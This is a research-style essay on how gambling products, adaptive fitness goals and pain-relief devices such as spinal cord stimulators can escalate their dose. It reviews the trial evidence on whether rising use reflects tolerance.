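How much people gamble and how much that varies are better established warning signs than rising stakes. Delfabbro and colleagues reviewed 58 papers and reports based on operators' records and found that behavior such as frequent or highly variable gambling can help predict proxies for harm, including customers banning themselves from a site. Few of the studies checked these predictions against gamblers' own reports of problems, and many used data from the same operators.

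High variability could partly reflect rising stakes, but bets can also vary without rising. Someone who bets €1, €1, €2, €2, €4 and €4 is escalating, while someone who bets the same amounts in the order €4, €1, €2, €4, €1 and €2 has the same variability but is not escalating. Researchers would have to look at the order of the bets to tell these people apart.

In the French lottery data, the heaviest gamblers seemed to have the most problems. The highest-risk 4.8% of customers had the largest losses and the most signs of chasing them. A risk-assessment tool gave 39% of this group its highest warning, but the tool itself uses wagers and deposits, so some overlap with heavy gambling is expected. Only customers in this group used the site's self-exclusion option, but they numbered just six of the 1,152 customers in the data.

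*The Predictive Role of Tolerance and Health Problems in Problem Gambling* (Horváth, Paksi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that a gambler's own report of rising bets predicts harm. The study surveyed 335 young adults in Budapest in 2019 and again in 2020, all of whom had gambled in the year before each survey. In the first survey, 19 (5.7%) reported tolerance on the PGSI. Reporting tolerance predicted that they would report financial problems, criticism from other people and a belief that they had a gambling problem in the second survey.

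The PGSI item may therefore be a useful warning sign even if it does not measure tolerance. For example, chasing losses could lead someone to answer yes and later leave them in debt. Horváth and colleagues doubt that the item measures tolerance correctly and warn against drawing causal conclusions. Only eight people in the first survey had severe gambling problems. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* found that tolerance was the second most central criterion, after withdrawal, among men in treatment. This supports its use in diagnosis but again does not explain why the men were raising their bets.

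A German study has collected data that could help show whether gamblers' average stakes rise before they develop gambling disorder. *Characteristics and prediction of risky gambling behaviour study* (Czernecka, Wirkus and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of 607 customers of the sports betting company Tipico, 325 of whom took part again a year later. The researchers also have Tipico's monthly records, which include the total staked and the number of bets, so they could calculate each month's average stake.

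### How games can raise the dose at the same stake

The speed of a game has a large effect on the dose. Suppose a slot machine costs $1 a spin and keeps 10% of the money on average. At one spin every six seconds, a player makes 600 bets an hour and can expect to lose $60. At one every three seconds, the expected loss is $120. A limit on the stake would not prevent this increase. Harris, Gous and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Gambling Event Frequency, Motor Response Inhibition, Arousal*, note that problem gamblers prefer faster games, which are also associated with larger losses and difficulty quitting. This preference makes it hard to tell whether faster games cause problem gambling or attract problem gamblers, but anyone who plays a faster game for the same time at the same stake can expect to lose more. Faster play may also make the excitement fade sooner, since responses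 generally fade faster when a stimulus comes more often.

Many slot machines let players bet on several lines of symbols at once, each of which can pay out separately. At 5 cents a line, going from 10 lines to 20 raises the cost of a spin from 50 cents to $1, but a player who thinks of it as a five-cent game may not feel that they have raised their bet.

Multi-line bets also produce losses disguised as wins. If one of the 20 lines pays 30 cents, the player has lost 70 cents, but the machine responds with the lights and sounds of a win. Mike Dixon and coworkers found that these outcomes produced about as large a skin response in novice players as real wins did, and a larger one than ordinary losses. In the 2014 experiment by Lole and colleagues, however, people who already gambled reacted no differently to disguised losses than to ordinary ones. Perhaps experienced players have learned to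 recognize disguised losses, or the lights and sounds have lost their effect through repetition. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the contrast between their results is only weak evidence of habituation.

A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. *Gambling and virtual reality* summarizes evidence that near misses can raise the heart rate and encourage people to keep playing, much as wins do. The raised heart rate could reflect frustration rather than pleasure, but either way the machine has produced a strong reaction without paying out.

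These features do not necessarily push stakes up. By making each dollar more exciting, they may let a player stay at a low stake for longer, while losing more money overall. If the effect fades, the player may place larger bets to replace it. To find out, researchers would need to compare how stakes change over several months on machines with and without these features.

### Bonuses, VIP schemes and predictive models

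A slot machine can have all of these features and still work the same way for every player. Personalization starts when an operator uses a player's record to decide what to offer them, for instance by sending a bonus to someone who has stopped playing.

Targeted bonuses could concentrate gambling among vulnerable people without the operator intending it. In the trial of inducements, the amounts wagered varied much more in the group that received an inducement than in the control group, and at-risk gamblers accounted for most of the extreme amounts. A model that sent bonuses to whoever responded most would therefore tend to select these gamblers, even without estimating their tolerance or identifying them as at risk.

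Catania and Griffiths count repeated requests for bonuses as a possible sign that a customer has run out of money, so a model that looks for problem gambling could use them as a warning sign. A model trained to increase deposits might instead learn that customers who ask for a bonus are especially likely to use one, and target them with offers.

Bonuses might also escalate. If a customer stopped responding to €10 offers but still responded to €20, a predictive model could learn to send €20. The customer would have become tolerant to the offer, which is different from tolerance to the game. The operator pays for the bonus, so the increases should stop when an offer costs more than it is likely to bring in. The operator has no such reason to stop customers from raising their own stakes.

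VIP schemes give heavy spenders benefits such as free bets, event tickets or a personal account manager. They can increase how much people bet by setting targets. Suppose gold status requires betting €1,000 a month and platinum requires €2,000. Someone who has already bet €1,600 has a reason to bet another €400, even if they are getting bored. To keep platinum status, they have to bet €2,000 again the next month. Rising spending in a VIP scheme is therefore poor evidence of tolerance unless researchers can separate out the effect of the rewards.

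Operators also use machine learning to identify customers at risk. Czernecka and colleagues describe a self-learning algorithm at Tipico that looks for signs of gambling-related problems in customers' betting records and communications. Its inputs include how much and how widely they bet, their complaints, and strong emotions that staff notice in shops, on the phone or in emails. Tipico says the algorithm performs well, and the researchers plan to check its warnings against clinical diagnoses.

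None of these studies shows an operator adjusting a game to an individual's tolerance, but none of them looked for this. Operators' use of machine learning has also probably changed a good deal since the 2023 description of Tipico's algorithm. Account records do not measure excitement directly, so a system that tracked tolerance would have to infer it from something like shorter sessions, which could equally mean that the player was short of money. A system could also raise customers' stakes without measuring excitement, by learning which customers deposit more after seeing high-stakes games.

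## What happens when a fitness app adjusts its goals to past performance?

A fitness app that raises its goals as the user improves is usually doing what the user wants, because a body that has adapted to training needs more of it to keep getting fitter. Escalation becomes harmful when the load rises faster than the body can recover. It is also harmful when every success raises the goal and nothing lowers it, because each success then leaves the user with a goal they are more likely to miss. In trials of adaptive goals, the usual problem has been people drifting back toward their old habits, and the average results show no sign of runaway escalation.

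### Percentile goals

Adams, Sallis and colleagues (2013), in *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults*, set each day's step goal from the person's own recent days:

1. Take the step counts for the last nine days.
2. Rank them from lowest to highest.
3. Set the next day's goal at the 60th percentile.
4. After that day, drop the oldest count, add the newest and repeat.

Suppose the nine counts, from lowest to highest, are 4,000, 4,400, 4,900, 5,100, 5,600, 6,000, 6,300, 7,000 and 8,200. Sixty percent of nine is 5.4, which rounds up to sixth place, so the goal is 6,000. The sixth-lowest count is also the fourth-highest, so whatever the counts, the person has reached the new goal on at least four of the last nine days.

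Now suppose the person catches flu and manages only 1,500, 1,800, 2,000, 2,200, 2,500, 2,700 and 3,000 steps over the next seven days. The two older days still in the window both have higher counts, so the sixth-lowest count, which sets the goal, is now 2,700. Once the person recovers, four days of at least 5,000 steps bring the goal back to 5,000 or more. In the 2013 trial, one woman's steps dropped sharply around day 100 because of an illness. Her goals fell too, and her activity recovered over the following months.

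A simpler rule would raise the goal by 10% after each success and never lower it. The table compares the two rules, starting each time from the original nine days and a goal of 6,000.

| What the person does next | Percentile goal | Goal under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Walks 20,000 steps in one day, replacing the 4,000-step day | 6,300 | 6,600 |
| Has the week of flu | 2,700 | 6,000 |
| Exactly meets the goal ten days in a row | 6,000 | About 15,600 |

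The 10% rule raises the goal but never lowers it. Few people would follow it to 15,600 steps, and the health benefits may run out well before that. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* cites research in which the risk of death stopped falling at about 8,800 steps a day. Someone whose best recent day was 8,200 steps would probably get stuck at about 8,800, the goal after four successes. The goal would stay there through illness and holidays, and the user would miss it almost every day.

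Percentile goals can climb as well. If a person beat every goal by 5%, the goal would eventually rise by 5% every four days, or by about 63% in 40 days. Unlike a goal that only rises, it would come down again when the person could no longer keep up.

A percentile goal falls when the user does less, so in this respect it works in the opposite direction from a system that follows tolerance. The main risk is therefore that the goal drops to match a user's inactivity. After the week of flu, a person who wanted to stay inactive could meet their goals indefinitely with 2,700 steps a day.

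The rule also gives people a reason to hold back if they are paid for meeting goals. Participants in the 2013 trial earned a dollar each time they met one, so someone who always stopped exactly at the goal would have collected the full amount without ever facing a higher goal. On average, participants met 58% of their goals, while the researchers had expected about 40%. They could have been improving faster than the goals rose, or aiming for the goal and then stopping.

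### Do adaptive goals work better than fixed ones?

The 2013 trial randomly assigned 20 inactive, overweight adults to percentile goals or a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day for six months. After statistical adjustment, the percentile group added 2,728 steps a day and the fixed group added 1,598, a difference of 1,130. Both groups reached 10,000 steps on about 23% of days.

This was a promising result from a very small trial, but the goals may not have caused it. The percentile group also received praise and a dollar for each goal they met, while the fixed group received monthly payments for uploading their data. Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017) separated the two factors in WalkIT, a four-month trial reported in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*. They divided 96 adults into four groups, pairing each type of goal with immediate rewards in one group and delayed rewards in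 another.

At first, fixed goals seemed to do better. Activity during the program averaged 2,630 steps a day above baseline with fixed goals and 2,149 with percentile goals, though this difference was not statistically significant. But daily step counts then fell by 18.3 steps each day with fixed goals and 7.7 with percentile goals, a drop of about 2,000 and 850 steps a day, respectively, over 110 days. In the model, the percentile group was 1,030 steps a day ahead by the end. Immediate rewards added 746 steps a day on average but did not slow the decline.

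The 10,000-step goal stayed the same throughout WalkIT while its effect shrank, as we would expect if people habituated to it. They may also have become discouraged, since 10,000 steps was far above their usual level. Percentile goals would help with either problem because they change from day to day and stay achievable.

*Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) reports a larger trial that followed 512 insufficiently active adults for a year. The odds of doing at least one bout of moderate or vigorous activity on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with fixed ones. Daily activity rose by 16.5 minutes with immediate rewards and 9.9 minutes with delayed ones. This is the best evidence that adaptive goals keep helping beyond the first few months, at least in getting people to do some activity each day.

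*Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) tested a more ambitious method with an app called CalFit. Its algorithm used each person's past steps and goals to model how that person responded to goals. Every week, it chose the goals that the model predicted would lead to the most steps in future. The model assumed that meeting a goal today makes a person more likely to meet later ones, so raising goals until they were unachievable could reduce the number of steps it predicted.

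The trial lasted ten weeks and involved 64 university employees. Daily steps fell by 390 in the group with personalized goals and by 1,350 in the group with a fixed goal of 10,000. The difference of 960 steps was statistically significant, but the true figure could plausibly be between 90 and 1,830. Both declines were measured from the first week with the app, when both groups had goals that rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. Nobody measured how much people walked before that, so the declines do not show that people ended up less active than before they installed the app. The trial also did not compare the algorithm with a percentile rule, so it cannot show whether the added complexity was worthwhile.

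### Prompts that wear out

Many fitness apps also send messages that encourage people to move, and these can lose their effect quickly. The first trial of HeartSteps, a research app, followed 44 people for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's situation. At the start of the trial, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps over the next half hour, roughly doubling the usual number. Averaged over the whole trial, it added only 59. Because the timing of the suggestions was random, this is strong evidence that the effect faded. It is not evidence of tolerance, because the app never tried a stronger message to see whether that would restore the effect.

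The HeartSteps team designed the next version to take this into account. According to *Personalized HeartSteps*, the algorithm keeps a running count of recent prompts, *X*, and updates it at each of the five daily decision times:

*X*(next) = 0.95*X* + 1 if the app has sent a prompt since the last decision time

*X*(next) = 0.95*X* if it has not

If the app sent a prompt every time, the count would approach 20. A week without prompts would reduce it by about 83%. This is the same kind of equation as the one for tolerance in the small model, with a fading rate of 0.05. But the count measures only the prompts sent, and the 0.95 is the same for everyone, so someone who tires of prompts unusually fast has the same count as anyone else with the same history.

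The algorithm then estimates how many extra steps a prompt would produce now and how much sending it would reduce the benefit of later prompts. The more likely it is that the immediate gain outweighs the later loss, the more likely the app is to send the prompt. The designers kept the probability of sending between 10% and 80%, partly so that the algorithm would keep learning. A user who has stopped responding will therefore get fewer prompts but will still get some.

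In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm did better for 29 of 37 people than one that considered only the next half hour. A pilot with eight real users exposed two weaknesses. One user did not appear to respond to prompts, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%, which the designers thought was probably too high. Another responded well until about July 10, but the algorithm did not start to cut back on prompts until July 16. At five decision times a day, that left around 30 chances to send prompts that were losing their effect. The designers were revising the algorithm in response.

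An algorithm may appear to have adapted to a user when it has not. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Did we personalize?* that the HeartSteps algorithm makes some choices at random, which can produce a convincing pattern by luck. For one of the trial's 91 users, for example, the algorithm seemed to have learned that prompts worked better at times of day when the person's activity was more regular. To check such cases, the researchers simulate users for whom there is nothing to learn, run the algorithm on them many times, and see how often a similar pattern appears. The same check would be useful for any claim that an app has detected a user's rising tolerance.

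Prompts may also recover their effect. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm based on the assumption that prompts lose effectiveness with use and regain it with rest. It performed better than existing methods on data from two earlier trials, one of them about physical activity. But in a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients, text messages to those with an Apple Watch seemed to raise step counts by 10% in the first month, although this could have been chance (HCPLive, 2024). The messages had almost no effect over the next three months, then raised step counts by 6% in the last two. Neither habituation nor rest easily explains this pattern. Perhaps the season changed, or patients' health improved enough for them to act on the messages again. A company that had looked only at the first four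 months might have concluded that its messages had permanently lost their effect and needed to be more forceful.

The HeartSteps team has run four trials since 2015 and refined the algorithm or the protocol each time, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe plans to optimize for how people feel about physical activity instead of the number of steps they take in the next half hour, because recent evidence suggests that these feelings better predict whether people stay active. The new target is also safer with respect to escalation, because an algorithm that maximizes steps could count an exhausting, unpleasant week as a success, while one that tracks people's feelings about exercise would be more likely to count it as a failure.

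### When load outruns recovery

Injuries are the clearest sign that load has risen too fast. *How much running is too much?* (2025) followed 5,205 adult runners for 18 months using data from their Garmin devices, and 35% reported an overuse injury. The researchers compared the length of each run with the runner's longest run in the previous 30 days.

| Increase over the longest run in the past 30 days | Injury rate compared with runs up to 10% longer |
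|---|---|
| More than 10%, up to 30% | 64% higher |
| More than 30%, up to 100% | 52% higher |
| More than 100% | 128% higher |

Week-to-week changes in total distance showed no relationship with injury. An app that limits only weekly distance would miss the kind of increase that seems risky, which is a jump in the length of a single run. For example, a runner who switches from three 10 km runs a week to runs of 15, 10 and 5 km still covers 30 km, but the 15 km run is 50% longer than any in the past month.

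A limit on single runs would have a different gap, because it would let small increases add up. Under the 10% rule, a runner who started at 6 km would reach about 15.6 km after ten successful runs. Each run would be at most 10% longer than the one before, so all of them would fall into the study's lowest-risk category. Lindman and Nielsen, in a blog post also titled *How much running is too much?*, write that increases of 1% to 10% carry some risk too, and that other studies need to confirm the findings. A percentile rule applied to running distance would be more cautious, because its goal can never be longer than the runner's longest recent run.

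The study is large but observational. Runners who feel strong are more likely to attempt a long run, and those with a sore knee are more likely to cut one short, so the comparison may understate the risk. This selection might also explain the odd finding that runners whose weekly distance rose more, compared with their average for the previous three weeks, had fewer injuries.

Many sports watches use that comparison, known as the acute:chronic workload ratio. In Aarhus University's *Everything we thought about running injury development was wrong, study shows*, the lead researcher, Rasmus Nielsen, says that millions of runners therefore get incorrect guidance every day. He says the method was developed for team sports and relied on a study of 28 people. The university's announcement also says that injury risk rises "exponentially" with the length of the run, but this overstates the data.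 The estimated risk was slightly lower for increases of 30 to 100% than for smaller ones, and clearly higher only when runners more than doubled their distance.

Overuse injuries also seem to give little warning. *A Paradigm Shift in Understanding Overuse Running-Related Injuries* (2025) examined 1,199 of them and found that only about 7% of the runners had already had a problem 28 days earlier. Any goal that adjusts to past performance, including a percentile goal, falls only after the runner has slowed down, and by then the injury may already have happened.

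### Streaks and compulsive exercise

A streak counts how many days in a row a user has met a goal, and returns to zero after a miss. Even if the goal never changes, a rest day erases more as the streak grows. A user who stays in bed with a fever loses a count of 3 on day 3, but a count of 200 on day 200. Under a percentile rule, a day in bed replaces only one of the nine daily counts used to set the next goal, and may make that goal easier.

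A person who runs on an injured ankle to save a streak is like a gambler who keeps betting to hold on to platinum status, and does not necessarily have a tolerance to exercise. Someone could keep running because of both the streak and tolerance, so a researcher would have to remove the streak counter and see whether the person was then content to rest.

The goal-setting trials are a poor guide to how common such problems are. They measured steps and active minutes, so a participant who exercised through an illness would have looked like a success. They also enrolled few people likely to exercise too much. Both earlier trials by Adams and his colleagues recruited inactive, overweight adults, and Zhou and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of an eating disorder, a group in which compulsive exercise is a particular concern. Good average results in these trials therefore don't rule out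 harm to a minority of users. For now, the case against streaks that allow no rest days depends more on the incentives they create than on measured harm.

### What users know about how their goals move

Participants in WalkIT knew that their next goal could rise, fall or stay the same, and the researchers published the exact rule. It is less clear how much commercial apps disclose. Li and colleagues write that many popular trackers still give all users the same goals and generic messages, which would rule out escalation tailored to the individual. But they rely on a 2019 review, and apps have probably changed a lot since then.

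A company's most useful disclosure would be what makes a goal fall, and how soon. It could call its goals "personalized" under either the percentile rule or the 10% rule, and a user who was steadily improving might not notice the difference for weeks. The difference would become clear after an illness or a holiday, when the percentile goal would have fallen to a level the user could manage and the 10% goal would not have changed.

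## How do pain devices respond when relief fades?

Pain treatment is a closer test of tolerance than exercise, because a patient whose relief fades wants only the old relief back. Many people with implanted stimulators lose relief, and doctors often call this tolerance, but it is unclear how much of the loss is due to tolerance. On most devices, the patient or a clinician decides whether to raise the stimulation level. The best-studied automatic system adjusts its current after every pulse to keep a nerve signal steady, so fading relief alone does not make it raise the current.

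### How a spinal cord stimulator works

To implant a spinal cord stimulator, a surgeon threads thin wires with electrodes, called leads, into the space just outside the membrane around the spinal cord and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin. Conventional stimulation activates the nerve fibers that carry touch, which produces a tingling feeling over the painful area. The original idea was that activity in these fibers can block pain signals on their way to the brain, but researchers still don't fully understand how stimulation relieves pain. About 34,000 people a year receive a stimulator, according to *Neuromodulation and Habituation* (Patil, Levasseur and Gupta, 2024).

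*Neurostimulation for Intractable Chronic Pain* (Deer, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the three main settings. Amplitude is the strength of the current in milliamperes (mA), pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, and frequency is the number of pulses per second. The charge in a pulse is its amplitude multiplied by its width. A 6 mA pulse lasting 300 microseconds delivers 1.8 microcoulombs, so 40 such pulses a second deliver a dose of 72 microcoulombs per second. Doubling either the amplitude or the frequency would double this dose, so a record of amplitude alone may not show a rise in dose.

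On a conventional stimulator, the clinician sets the program and the patient turns the amplitude up or down, as Fishman, Antony and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Evolution of Neuromodulation in the Treatment of Chronic Pain*. The clinician or the patient therefore decides on any adjustment for tolerance.

### How often do patients lose the benefit?

The largest set of figures comes from US Medicare claims for 2013 to 2020, which Deer, Pope and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Clinical Longevity of 106,462 Rechargeable and Primary Cell Spinal Cord Stimulators*. Surgeons had removed and not replaced 5.1% of 79,606 rechargeable devices within one year, 12.5% within three, 17.6% within five and 22.0% within seven. The seven-year figure for 25,856 non-rechargeable devices was 19.2%. Two of the eight researchers worked for Abbott, which makes stimulators.

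These figures cover removals for any reason. Smaller studies that recorded the reasons disagree about how many removals are due to poor relief:

- *Therapy-Related Explants After Spinal Cord Stimulation* reviewed 955 implants at four European centers. Surgeons removed 180 of them, 94 because of inadequate relief.
- *Long-term safety of spinal cord stimulation systems in a prospective, global registry* followed 1,289 people for up to three years. Of 98 removals, 32 were for inadequate relief.
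- *Sustainability of Pain Reduction from Trial Stimulation to Long-Term Follow-Up* reports 44 removals among 155 patients. The researchers analyzed the reasons for 21 of these, and 17 were for inadequate relief.

Inadequate relief accounted for between a third and four-fifths of removals. Removal rates also depend on how long patients are followed. *Long-term explantation risk in patients with chronic pain*, a Swedish study of 400 patients, had no manufacturer involvement. According to NYSORA's *Long-term spinal cord stimulator failure*, 24% of the patients had their device removed, but the estimated risk over ten years was nearly 40%. The estimate is higher because it allows for patients whom the researchers had not yet followed for ten years.

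Removals are an imperfect measure of lost relief. Some people who lose relief switch the device off and leave it in place, while others have a working device removed because they need an MRI scan. Deer, Jain and colleagues cite an older review of published studies that looked at relief directly. It found that stimulation was successful in 62% of patients after one year, 53% after five and 35% after ten.

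### Is the loss of relief tolerance?

An international expert committee (Deer, Russo and colleagues, 2024, *The Neurostimulation Appropriateness Consensus Committee (NACC)*) put the frequency of "tolerance or habituation" at 13% to 34% of patients, defining it as the loss of pain relief from a stimulator that otherwise works. This definition is much broader than tolerance in the strict sense, where a stronger stimulus would restore the effect. The committee acknowledged that increasing the stimulation may or may not help these patients. It traced the field's use of "tolerance" to a 2006 paper by Kumar and coworkers, who chose the word "for lack of a better descriptive term". The committee now prefers "loss of efficacy".

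Relief can fade for several other reasons. Scar tissue can form around a lead, or the lead can shift. The committee cites a review of 2,753 patients, 13.2% of whom had leads that moved. The underlying disease can get worse, or the patient can develop a new pain that the stimulator wasn't meant to treat. The initial relief may also have been partly a placebo response that wore off.

A clinician could narrow down the cause by measuring how strongly the nerves respond to a fixed current. The table shows the result expected under each explanation.

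| Cause | Nerve response to the same current | Result of raising the current |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance in the pain pathways | Unchanged | Relief returns, at least for a time |
| Scar tissue, or a lead farther from the cord | Weaker | Relief may return |
| Worse disease or a new pain | Usually unchanged | Uncertain |
| Fading placebo response | Unchanged | Relief returns only if the change renews the patient's hopes |

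Scar tissue is the cause of fading relief that is easiest to mistake for tolerance, because the patient needs more current and gets relief from it. But the nervous system has not adapted, and the extra current only brings nerve stimulation back to its old level.

Some patients regain relief after switching the stimulator off for a few weeks. This is some evidence for real tolerance, since a break would not be expected to help if a lead had moved. However, patients who take a break when their pain is unusually bad may improve afterward in any case. Habituation also occurs in the spinal cord, where Thompson and Spencer studied it in the 1960s. *State of the Art in Neuromodulation or Spinal Cord Stimulation Therapy* (Abdul, Patel and colleagues, 2026) still lists neural adaptation and habituation as the most commonly cited explanations, though they are not necessarily well tested.

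### Did the stimulation work in the first place?

If much of the early relief is a placebo response, patients who lose it have not become tolerant to the current. A Norwegian-led team under Hara gave 50 people with leg pain after back surgery periods of burst stimulation, which delivers pulses in rapid clusters, and periods of placebo. According to *A Care-Level-Stratified Algorithm for Neuromodulation in Persistent Spinal Pain Syndrome Type 2*, burst stimulation reduced disability no more than placebo did. No manufacturer funded the trial. Sherwood, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on recent spinal cord stimulation publications*, object that the pulse pattern differed from those used in established treatments. If so, the trial is good evidence against that pattern but weaker evidence against stimulation in general.

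Fishman and colleagues describe two earlier placebo-controlled trials of high-frequency stimulation. In one, 5,882 pulses a second relieved pain better than lower frequencies, which did about as well as placebo. In the other, people who had already responded to conventional stimulation did no better on 5,000 pulses a second than on placebo.

A Cochrane review by Traeger and coworkers concluded that spinal cord stimulation "probably has little to no sustained benefit over placebo" for low back pain. Durbhakula, Broachwala and colleagues (2023) argue in *Striking errors in the methodology, execution, and conclusions* that the review's methods were seriously flawed and its conclusions went too far. Both sides lack long placebo-controlled trials. Most existing trials switch each patient between real and placebo stimulation for short periods, so they cannot show whether a real benefit fades over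 several years.

The way doctors select patients may also make some loss of relief inevitable. Patients usually get a permanent implant only if a temporary one helps them for a few days. Some will pass this test because they have high hopes or are having a good week. Their pain will tend to return later, even if their nerves respond to the current as before.

### Does the current rise over time?

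If patients or clinicians were adjusting the device to keep up with tolerance, the amplitude should rise over months or years. Few published studies report this. One exception is *Integrating dorsal root ganglion stimulation with transforaminal lumbar interbody fusion*, which followed 15 people who received a related device during back surgery. This device stimulates clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord. The average amplitude rose from 0.49 mA a day after the operation to 0.70 mA at 12 weeks and 0.76 mA at 12 months.

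Amplitude rose 43% in the first 12 weeks and only 9% in the next nine months. This apparent plateau is poor evidence of tolerance because staff set the amplitude about 20% below the level at which the patient felt tingling, and did not raise it in response to fading relief. Healing around the leads could have changed that level. The 12-month average also leaves out two of the 15 people, who had no active leads by then.

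A patient who is losing relief might even turn the current down. Parker, Karantonis and Single (2020), in *Hypothesis for the mechanism of action of ECAP-controlled closed-loop systems*, distinguish tolerance, in which patients raise the current to keep the benefit, from intolerance, in which they lower it because the stimulation has become unpleasant. Both groups gradually lose relief, so in a clinic with equal numbers of each, the average current could stay flat while many patients got worse.

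### Closed-loop stimulation

Even without tolerance, the effect of a fixed current varies because the spinal cord moves closer to the leads or farther away when a person lies down, coughs or bends. The same pulse can feel too strong in one position and do nothing in another. Closed-loop stimulators correct for this by measuring the evoked compound action potential (ECAP) after each pulse. The ECAP is the combined electrical response of the nerve fibers that the pulse activated. According to *Closed-loop SCS and sensing*, the device makes the next pulse stronger if this response is too small and weaker if it is too large.

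Suppose the target response is 20 microvolts (µV), and a sitting patient needs 6 mA to produce it. When the patient lies down, the spinal cord moves closer to the leads, and 6 mA produces 30 µV. The device lowers the current until the response is back to 20 µV, perhaps at 5 mA. When the patient sits up again, the device returns to 6 mA. Because it lowers the current as readily as it raises it, these adjustments don't add up to a steady increase.

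Suppose that after two years the same 20 µV relieves only half as much pain. The device still measures 20 µV, which matches its target, so it doesn't change the current. It has no measure of the patient's pain. A device that collected a pain score each evening and raised the current after every bad one would be responding to tolerance, and could escalate as in the small model.

Closed-loop stimulation can still escalate in two ways. If scar tissue weakens the nerve response, the device raises the current to compensate, although the nerves receive no more stimulation than before. The patient or clinician can also raise the target nerve response. Detecting escalation therefore requires tracking both the target and the current.

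### The EVOKE trial

EVOKE, the main trial of closed-loop stimulation, compared it with fixed-output stimulation in 134 people with severe back and leg pain at 13 US sites. Mekhail, Levy and colleagues (2024) report the three-year results in *ECAP-controlled closed-loop versus open-loop SCS for the treatment of chronic pain*. All patients received the same device and were randomly assigned to have its feedback loop switched on or off, with 67 in each group. Patients, investigators and the staff who assessed outcomes did not know who was in which group. The main measure was how many patients reported at least a 50% reduction in pain.

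| Time after implant | Closed-loop | Fixed output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 82.3% | 60.3% |
| 12 months | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| 24 months | 79.1% | 53.7% |
| 36 months | 77.6% | 49.3% |

Part of the fixed-output group's apparent decline after the first year may come from a change in who was counted. The first two rows cover fewer people than the last two, which cover all 67 in each group, including 8 in the closed-loop group and 13 in the fixed-output group who never received a permanent implant. Between 24 and 36 months, when the comparison is fair, the number of people with good relief fell from 53 to 52 in the closed-loop group and from 36 to 33 in the fixed-output group.

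The 36-month figures may also understate how much relief faded. Only 44 closed-loop and 42 fixed-output patients completed the last visit. For most of the others, the researchers used the last pain score they had, which assumes that relief stayed the same after the person left. They did this so that the results would not reflect only patients who were doing well, but the method can easily miss a slow decline. Patients could also switch treatments after 24 months, but the analysis kept them in their original groups. Of the 40 who tried switching, 32 ultimately chose closed-loop stimulation.

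Surgeons removed 18 of the 113 permanent implants over three years. They removed three because the implants had lost their effect, and all three were in the fixed-output group. Other reasons for removal included infection and the need for an MRI scan.

Saluda Medical, which makes the device, funded the trial, and 15 of the paper's authors were affiliated with the company. This does not invalidate the results, and the blinding is a strength, but the lack of a placebo group is a more important limitation. The trial shows that closed-loop stimulation worked better than the fixed-output version, but not how much of the relief in either group came from the current. *A Care-Level-Stratified Algorithm*, which also notes the sponsorship, describes Hara's trial as the only rigorously blinded, placebo-controlled one in the field.

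### What EVOKE suggests about tolerance

The average current at 36 months was similar in the two groups, at 6.6 mA with closed-loop stimulation and 6.0 mA without it. But the most common nerve response outside the clinic was about twice as large in the closed-loop group, at 19.8 µV versus 9.8 µV. If tolerance built up in proportion to how strongly stimulation activated the nerves, the closed-loop group should have lost more relief, but it appears to have lost less. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Spinal Cord Stimulation* also questions whether tolerance explains the loss of effect, given the sustained relief in this group.

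Deer, Russo and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, that overly strong pulses wear down the nervous system's response and that closed-loop stimulation reduces habituation by avoiding them. Parker and colleagues compared a week of pulses in two EVOKE patients they picked to illustrate the difference. With fixed output, 11.8% of pulses exceeded the patient's maximum comfort level and 26.8% were too weak for the patient to feel. With closed-loop stimulation, the figures were 0.3% and 2.1%. Deer, Russo and Parker all worked for Saluda.

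EVOKE's results cannot distinguish between these accounts, because the closed-loop group had both a stronger typical response and fewer extreme pulses. Still, the trial came close to a useful test of tolerance because it held the nerve response near a target for up to three years. If strong tolerance had developed gradually over that time, relief should have fallen noticeably, but most patients reported that it did not. This is decent evidence against large, slow tolerance in people who respond well at first, although the trial would not have detected tolerance that developed before the three-month visit.

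### Stimulation through the skin

Researchers have tested tolerance more directly with transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation (TENS), which sends current through pads on the skin and needs no surgery. Kathleen Sluka, a physical therapy researcher, and her coworkers gave daily TENS to rats with inflamed knees. At a constant intensity, the treatment had stopped working by the fifth day, but it still worked that day when they raised the intensity by 10% a day. This fits the strict definition of tolerance, because a stronger stimulus preserved the effect.

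The experiment was too short to show whether the rise would have leveled off. If each increase were 10% of the previous day's intensity, the current would double in just over a week, and a person would soon find it painful. Sluka's group also combined low and high frequencies, which delayed tolerance in rats by about five days without raising the intensity.

Researchers tested transcutaneous electrical nerve stimulation (TENS) on 100 healthy volunteers over five days. On the first day, TENS raised the amount of pressure they could take before it hurt. By the fifth day, it did no better than placebo. The volunteers had no disease that could worsen and no implanted lead that could move, so this loss is better evidence of adaptation than most of the findings on implants. In a separate experiment, volunteers got more pain relief when researchers kept turning up the current during a session than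 when they left it unchanged. But patients who use TENS for years may respond differently from healthy people who receive it for a few days.

### Opioid pumps

A patient-controlled pump delivers an opioid, usually into a vein after surgery, when the patient presses a button. The clinician sets three limits:

- The demand dose is the amount that one successful press delivers.
- The lockout interval is the time after a dose during which further presses deliver nothing.
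- The hourly limit is the most the pump will deliver in an hour, however often the patient presses.

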